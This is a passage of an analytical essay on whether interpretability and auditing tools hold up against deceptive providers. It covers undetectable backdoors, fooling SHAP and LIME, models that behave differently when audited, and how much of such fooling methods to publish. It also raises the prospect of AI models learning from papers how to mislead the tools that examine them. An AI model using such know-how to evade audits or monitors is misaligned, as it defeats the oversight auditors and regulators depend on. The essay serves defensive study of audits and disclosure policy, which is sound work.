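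FRAUD-Detect works for yes-or-no decisions about two groups, and it defines fairness as equal approval rates. It doesn't need access to the company's model, because the people who complained supply their own data and the decisions they received. But an auditor with those records can compute the gap in actual approval rates without the detector. The detector adds evidence that the company's explanation is misleading, which could matter in deciding whether to punish the company.

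Asking about more people may not expose the deception. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a fairwashed explanation can also fit decisions about people it was not meant to explain, so they expect detection to be difficult. A second source of data can help, even if it contains errors. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), checking a provider's answers against such a source exposed one type of manipulation 80% of the time and another 57%.

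### Backdoors that no efficient tool can find

The most general negative result is a proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) that someone who trains a model for a customer can leave a backdoor in it that no efficient program can detect. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

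Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a provider can hide a backdoor in any model that the auditor can only query. If the auditor also has the parameters and the training data, their proof covers only certain simple learning methods. For those methods, no interpretability tool, existing or future, can detect the backdoor in a reasonable time.

The theorem's undetectable backdoors have to leave the model's behavior on ordinary inputs practically unchanged, so they can hide only what the model does on very rare inputs. A bank's supplier could use one to get favored customers approved, but a bank that regularly rejects people because of their race could not use one to hide this, since the discrimination would still appear in its decisions.

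Later work has narrowed the result. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure must learn the hidden rule from those examples, so an auditor with as many labeled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The proof assumes the auditor has examples that trigger the backdoor, and finding them may be the hardest part.

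*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, so auditors may not always need to find one. Whether this works depends on the pattern of correct answers in the task, which the model's provider does not control.

### Models that people can read directly

Since explaining a finished model is so difficult, a regulator could require a model that needs no separate explanation. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, favor models made of short if-then rules, and say that modern methods can find such rules that are about as accurate as complicated models. Such models are a realistic option for loans and insurance, but they can't replace a large language model.

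The experiment with law students suggests that reading a model's own rules can help, since few of the students who saw the biased bail model's rules would trust it.

However, companies often want to keep their rules secret, and Zhong and colleagues show how to explain individual decisions while revealing as little as possible. For example, a lender that rejects everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with incomes below 5,000 dollars. That is true, and Zhong and colleagues count it as completely faithful. But the applicant may conclude that waiting two years would help, when age makes no difference to the decision.

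They are meant to stop competitors from copying the model. The same freedom would let a lender choose which true reason to give, much as lenders can choose among counterfactual explanations. An auditor therefore needs the whole set of rules and has to trust that the lender uses it. Even then, a rule about postcodes may be easy to read and still exclude people by race.

### Proof that the provider ran the tool correctly

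Cryptography can verify whether a bank uses the model it claims to. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a bank that wants to keep its model secret but has to explain its decisions with LIME.

The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, which keeps them hidden but makes any later change detectable. When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify, without seeing the model, that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. LIME uses random numbers to generate altered copies of the customer's data. The bank commits to one random value and the customer sends another, and the system combines them so that neither side can manipulate the result.

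In tests on small neural networks, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a 13-kilobyte proof, which the customer could check in 0.12 seconds. These requirements seem acceptable for a loan, although they would be greater for a much larger model.

Yadav and colleagues' method prevents a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from rerunning LIME until it gets an explanation it prefers, but it doesn't make LIME informative. If the committed model can distinguish the applicants LIME invents from real ones, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, the bank can validly prove that it computed an explanation correctly even though the explanation is false. A customer who takes the proof as evidence that the explanation is true might be worse off than one who received only the explanation.

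### More access for auditors

An auditor who does not want to depend on the provider's explanation can ask for more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's parameters and internal activity, and retrain it to look for dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results.

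Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't reliably find rare failures through queries alone, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least queries. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and produce evidence about the system itself. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, which is too strong if the provider can recognize an audit and change the system's behavior during it, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests.

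Giving an auditor more access leaves a provider fewer places to hide something, but it doesn't make the auditor's tools reliable. Geirhos and colleagues fooled a tool that has full access to the network, and the theorem on backdoors applies even to some auditors who see every parameter. The auditor also has to trust that the model and documents are the real ones. Documents may help most when they lead to a better test, for example by showing which data a model learned from.

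### Choosing the test at random

An auditor can also keep the provider from knowing which tool to prepare for. Suppose there are six suitable tools, the provider has prepared its model to fool four of them, and any of the other two would expose it. If the auditor picks two at random, the chance that the provider has prepared for both is

(4/6) × (3/5) = 40%

With three tools it falls to 20%. But picking at random achieves nothing if the provider has prepared for all six. The calculation also holds only if fooling one tool doesn't fool another. One of the manipulations by Heo and colleagues often fooled a second tool but hardly ever a third, so an auditor should choose tools that rest on different assumptions.

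Randomness inside a single test has the same limit. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to a model's inputs can neutralize some backdoors, but a provider who knows the type and size of the noise can build a backdoor that survives it, even without predicting the exact values.

As with random test cases, the provider should commit to a model before anyone draws the tools. Drawing them jointly, as Yadav and colleagues do with LIME's random numbers, would also protect an honest provider from an auditor who keeps trying tools until one gives a bad result.

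### Reliable against whom?

Each of these methods works against only some kinds of deception, so an auditor has to decide which kinds are plausible before choosing a method.

| What a deceiver might do | What would help | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Use different models for decisions and explanations | A commitment and a proof with every decision | That customers check the proofs |
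| Choose flattering settings | The auditor sets them, and both sides draw the random numbers | That the tool answers the right question |
| Give a true but partial reason | Reading all the rules of a simple model | That the provider uses those rules |
| Train a model to treat test inputs differently | Real decisions, or tests drawn after the provider commits | That the records are complete, or that the provider has not prepared for every test |
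| Reword a text to change the active features | A certified stand-in for a robust model | That the rewording lies within the certified range and the labels are right |
| Plant a backdoor for rare inputs | Verified training, or removal without detection where possible | That the training method and its random numbers were sound |

If a tool should not assume good intent, it must give a correct answer, or "cannot tell", for every model the provider could submit. No tool does this when the provider can submit anything, but one may when the auditor restricts what can be submitted. For example, the auditor can have the provider commit to a model, which prevents a later switch, or require simple rules, which excludes most complicated disguises.

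An auditor's report should therefore state the threat model next to the result. For example, the finding "SHAP showed no influence of race" would be more useful if the auditor added that he or she chose the comparison group, that the bank committed to its model beforehand, and that nobody checked whether the model treats invented applicants like real ones. A reader who trusts the bank's engineers may accept that result, and one who doesn't will know to ask for the bank's decisions on real applicants.

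## Choices between full publication and secrecy

No interpretability tool withstands every deception, so researchers will keep finding new ways to fool the ones auditors use. They have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI researchers can separately release or hold back basic insights, detailed results, code, data sets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Researchers can also choose who learns of a method first and how long everyone else waits.

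### What each part gives to auditors and deceivers

Slack and colleagues could have announced only that a dishonest lender can get an innocent-looking ranking from SHAP. An examiner who believed them would have had a reason to run other tests, but would not have known which ones. If they had added that SHAP assumes a model treats invented applicants like real ones, the examiner could have concluded that the lender's decisions about real applicants are better evidence. But that sentence would also have given a skilled deceiver much of the idea behind the attack.

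| What researchers reveal | What an auditor gains | What a deceiver gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a tool has a weakness | A reason to run other tests | A reason to look for the weakness |
| Which assumption fails | A way to tell which results are doubtful and what to check instead | Much of the idea, for a skilled team |
| How badly the tool failed in experiments | Evidence that may persuade a skeptical superior | An estimate of whether an attempt is worth the cost |
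| The full method | A way to judge whether it threatens a particular audit, and to test repairs | Instructions, for those able to follow them |
| Working code | A quick test of the audit procedure | Most of the programming |
| A check that detects the deception | Something specific to do | Something to test a disguise against |

Withholding the code may only delay use of the method. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper often leads other people to make its method easier to use.

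The earlier example with invented numbers can show what partial publication might achieve. It had 100 dishonest providers and 1,000 honest ones, and the tool's ordinary errors misled 2% of the auditors who relied on it alone. If q is the share of dishonest providers who know the fooling method and r the share of auditors who rely on the tool alone, the number of wrong conclusions is

100 × q × r + 1,000 × 0.02 × r

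Suppose full publication raises q from 5% to 20%, while revealing only the failed assumption and a remedy raises it to 10%.

| Choice | q | r | Deliberate deceptions | Errors in honest audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5% | 60% | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Private warning that changes the practice of one in ten reliant auditors | 5% | 54% | 2.7 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| Assumption and remedy only, if half of the reliant auditors change | 10% | 30% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
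| Assumption and remedy only, if a quarter change | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Full publication, if half change | 20% | 30% | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Partial publication does best if it persuades as many auditors not to rely on the tool alone as full publication would. It may persuade fewer, because nobody outside the research team can check the claim. If more than 40% of auditors still rely on the tool alone after partial publication, full publication leads to fewer wrong conclusions in total but more deliberate deceptions.

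### GPT-2 and the two students

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but did not immediately release the trained parameters of the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where a delay gives companies time to fix a flaw before it is made public. OpenAI's delay could only give people time to prepare, because no company could fix their tendency to believe what they read.

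Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2 and published their version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also criticized OpenAI for delaying several months, when software researchers often wait only about one month.

The replication showed that OpenAI could not keep such a model to itself for long. But few spammers have the skills of those two students, so not everyone who might misuse the model could have built it. By publishing their copy, the students helped people who lacked these skills. One team's restraint therefore achieves little if other capable teams disagree with it.

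Other researchers released similar models more openly. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, to help people understand the threat and develop defenses. They published the code and data, but for several months other researchers had to email them to get the larger model's parameters. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. He may have changed his mind about the danger, but favoring publication whether or not a model is dangerous gives little help in deciding when to hold something back.

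Staged release would probably delay others from reproducing a fooling method even less than it did for GPT-2, since rewriting the method's code usually takes far less computing power than reproducing GPT-2's parameters did.

### A private warning to DNA companies

Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign a toxin's genetic code, and sent the results to four such companies to test their screening. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed. At a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised the researchers that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

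The publication of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) followed a procedure from computer security. The paper appeared in *Science* only after companies had widely adopted a repair for a weakness in biosecurity screening software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by Horvitz, describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to understand the weakness and repair the software.

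The team still had to decide how much to publish. Some of the government agencies and experts they consulted wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on tiered access, with tighter restrictions on more hazardous data and code. To get restricted material, researchers have to tell a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The rules allow material to be released once the risk subsides, and another organization to take over if the nonprofit closes. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently.

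After an AI tool took less than six hours to design 40,000 molecules that met its criteria for nerve agents, an earlier team of researchers published a warning but not the structures, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Tiered access is less strict because it lets approved scientists check the result and build on it.

The DNA case is probably the best example of a private warning that worked, though with reservations. The repaired software still missed a small fraction of the more than 75,000 redesigned sequences. The team also never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. There may also be very few people to stop, since James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years.

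It helped that the team could identify the companies that did the screening, that the companies could repair their software, and that they wanted to catch dangerous orders. An audit differs most on the last point, because when a researcher warns an AI provider about a fooling method, the provider may stand to gain from using it.

### Two cryptography disclosures in one week

Anthropic recently handled two discoveries in cryptography very differently. One was a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic sent its results privately to several cryptographers on November 16, 2026, and published the main papers with full proofs two weeks later. On the day of publication, a new group of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*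 (2026). The group found that, against current standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than known attacks. Publishing the method therefore gave attackers nothing they could use right away, while it let other researchers test the method and look for improvements.

The other discovery affected cryptography now in use. In a joint statement dated December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move faster to the newer standards, which do not have these weaknesses.

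This warning was useful even without the method because replacement standards already existed, so companies could switch without knowing what was wrong with the old ones. An examiner who hears only that SHAP has an undisclosed weakness has no comparable replacement to switch to.

Withholding the details also meant that other people had to vouch for the claim. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. It kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, while the US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to accelerate immediately. The two companies moved up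 their own switch to the first half of 2027. Each decision may be sensible for the systems it covers, but outsiders could not judge which one to imitate.

The secrecy caused other problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Rumors had started before the lattice papers came out. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a scrambled fingerprint of its title on November 29, and someone had worked out the title by the next morning. Elliot Glazer accused Anthropic and everyone who had kept the secret of causing unnecessary panic.

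Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the disclosure. Knodel observed that people took the launch of CIRG, a group meant to communicate calmly about such discoveries, as evidence of a catastrophe. Both explanations are plausible. Two weeks does not seem long to review difficult mathematics confidentially, but a secret shared with many people is hard to keep even for that time.

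| | GPT-2 | Screening of DNA orders | Cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who heard first** | The public | DNA companies and officials | The US government |
| **What researchers withheld** | Parameters of the larger versions, for several months | Hazardous data and code, except from approved researchers | The algorithms affected, the methods and the dates |
| **What defenders could do** | Prepare, but not patch | Repair the screening software | Switch to newer standards |
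| **What followed** | Two students published a replica | Companies adopted the repair before publication | Companies sped up their switch, but it is too early to know whether the secret will hold |

### Whom a researcher could warn

Barez and colleagues recommend a procedure similar to the DNA team's. They say anyone with a detailed analysis of how a deployed model fails should work with its developer on a fix before releasing the analysis. They also want researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior and to withhold them when warranted, but they oppose restricting interpretability research itself.

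This advice suits a flaw in a model, because the developer can usually address it and wants to. If a published analysis would help people get around a model's refusals, for example, the developer can strengthen the safeguards first. A fooling method instead exploits a flaw in the tool that examines the model. SHAP's maintainers may be able to change the software, but they have no list of the examiners, consultants and journalists who use it, and they can't remove the limits that theorems establish.

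A developer that uses a tool to check its own models should hear about a weakness early, since the developer would be among the first harmed. But if it also shows the tool's results to a regulator, an early warning means it knows about the weakness before the regulator does. Researchers could avoid this by telling the regulator no later than the developer.

Researchers could also give advance notice to banking supervisors, certification companies and the committees that write technical standards. These organizations can change their own procedures and instruct many examiners at once. However, the warning would not reach the private consultants who recommend SHAP, and the more people researchers told, the more likely a provider would also hear of it. A private warning therefore makes sense mainly as a short first step, with a publication date announced in advance.

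Delaying publication is useful only if someone uses the time. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release favor defense by putting extra work into defensive tools and advice and publishing those more fully than the rest. Researchers who develop a fooling method could use the delay to develop a check for it, as Bareeva and colleagues did, and to test whether examiners understand the instructions. If no check is possible, waiting mostly prolongs examiners' trust in a faulty tool.

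Researchers also have little reason to delay publishing an attack on a system that hardly anyone depends on yet. In July 2026, Anthropic published an improved attack on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme. No production system needed changing, and Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process the next day.

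### Who decides, and who gets access

Controlled access requires deciding who counts as a legitimate user. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching access to a tool's risk and balancing security against equitable access. That balance would be especially hard to achieve for fooling methods. A committee that looks at identity and affiliation might readily approve an engineer at a large AI company and hesitate over a freelance journalist, although the engineer's employer is more likely to face an inspection that the methods could help its product pass. People who ask for dangerous biological data usually have no such product.

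Restrictions also make it harder to check and improve on research. The teams that developed defenses against the attack on LIME and SHAP needed a working version of it. Under tiered access they could have applied for one, but each application takes time, and a promise of secrecy may prevent researchers from explaining why a defense fails. People who would never have applied may also have useful ideas. Restrictions do little good if an outsider could easily reconstruct the fooling method. They are easier to justify for a ready-made program that works against many tools without adaptation.

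A researcher could prove that a weakness exists without sharing the method. For example, an examiner could choose a biased model, and the researcher could return a version that makes the same decisions but passes the examiner's usual test. If the examiner can only query that version, the demonstration reveals much less than the code would. However, it would convince only the people who took part or who trust them.

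Whoever makes a discovery may be a poor judge of whether to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government when deciding what to say about the cryptographic weaknesses, and the public has to trust their assessment that there is no immediate threat. Both companies had reasons to be careful, since they depend on the same cryptography. An AI company would have a stronger conflict of interest if it discovered how to fool a tool it had used in its published safety assessments. Telling customers would undermine those assessments, while keeping quiet would protect the company's reputation and possibly the public.

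An independent group of researchers and examiners could assess a fooling method before publication and vouch for a warning that leaves out details, though it could only assess what a company chose to show it. Cryptography has a similar group, CIRG. Its 21 members, who include well-known cryptographers from several universities, advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. They take part as individuals, so their employers are not endorsing the advice.

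Academic review usually comes late in decisions about what to publish. Geirhos and colleagues discussed the risk of misuse in an impact statement printed with their finished paper, when the method was about to become public. A conference that wanted to influence such decisions would have to ask earlier, for example by requiring authors to say whom they had warned and why they were releasing code. Machine learning reviewers may know little about how auditors work, though, and authors can learn to write what reviewers expect. A public register of weaknesses, like those for software, might reach more auditors than conference papers do. Each entry could name the tool, the assumption that fails and the conclusions that a clean result doesn't support, without giving the method for fooling the tool.

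CIRG also urges AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, what the companies tried and how much effort they spent. Chris Peikert, one of its members, argues that without such reports people may needlessly abandon sound cryptography. Auditors have the same problem, because the literature covers many broken tools but far fewer failed attacks. If a skilled team reported that it had spent three months trying to fool a tool and failed, auditors would have more reason to choose that tool. Deceivers could also learn from the report which approaches to avoid, but this seems less useful to them than a working method. The report would have to describe the effort, because a brief failed attempt is weak evidence that a tool is sound.

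### Keeping papers out of training data

AI models might learn from published work how to mislead the tools that examine them. To reduce this risk, developers could leave such papers out of training data. Researchers can make this easier by including a distinctive string of characters in their files, which developers can search for when filtering. People could still read the papers, so this would avoid most of the harm that secrecy does to replication.

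This measure depends on every developer's cooperation, and outsiders usually can't check what a company trained on. A summary on someone else's website would not contain the string. A model that can search the internet may also find the paper while working, although developers could block particular pages. The measure is therefore more likely to reduce what a model knows by default than to keep the information from a model that looks for it.

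Filtering also has a drawback for auditors. Many will use AI agents to help examine models, and an agent that has never encountered the research on fooling SHAP may accept SHAP's low ranking of race as evidence that a model is fair. An auditor could give the agent the relevant papers, but only an auditor who already knew about the weakness would think to do so. Developers could reduce this problem by filtering out code and detailed methods while keeping plain statements of which assumptions fail.
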